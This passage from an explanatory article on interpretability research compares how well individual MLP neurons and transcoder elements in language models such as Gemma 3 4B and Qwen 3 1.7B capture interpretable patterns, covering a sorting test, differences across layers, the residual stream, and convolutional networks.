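Shabalin and Piotrowski also used a sorting test. Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then decided which unit a new excerpt belonged to. It was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder elements when all the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when the excerpts covered the full range of activations. Zimmermann and colleagues had found a similar drop when people judged images that activated neurons less strongly.

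Keeping only the strongest activations makes neurons easier to interpret but hides some of their other meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were active, but none responded only to red. Some transcoder elements that combined two to four neurons did respond specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate patterns that neurons mix.

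### Early layers and other parts of the network

The case for neurons is weaker in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, elements matching neurons accounted for almost none of the activations in the earliest layers but more than half from about the middle of the model onwards. In circuits from nine transcoders, these elements made up at most a third of the units in the first third of the layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may mix more patterns, which would fit Gurnee and colleagues' finding that combinations of early neurons represent compound words. But in Qwen 3 1.7B, the matching elements accounted for a larger share of activations in the first half of the model than in the second.

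The results for MLPs also don't carry over to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The residual stream combines the outputs of attention heads and many MLPs, so a pattern in it may depend on neurons in several layers. A single dictionary element can represent that combined pattern, while a circuit of neurons has to include each contribution separately.

Convolutional channels are a privileged basis, so similar methods might find small circuits of channels. But neither Arora and colleagues nor Shabalin and Piotrowski tested image networks. Arora and colleagues suggest that the gated MLPs in recent language models may let neurons represent more patterns without losing sparsity. Ordinary convolutional channels with a ReLU would not have this advantage.
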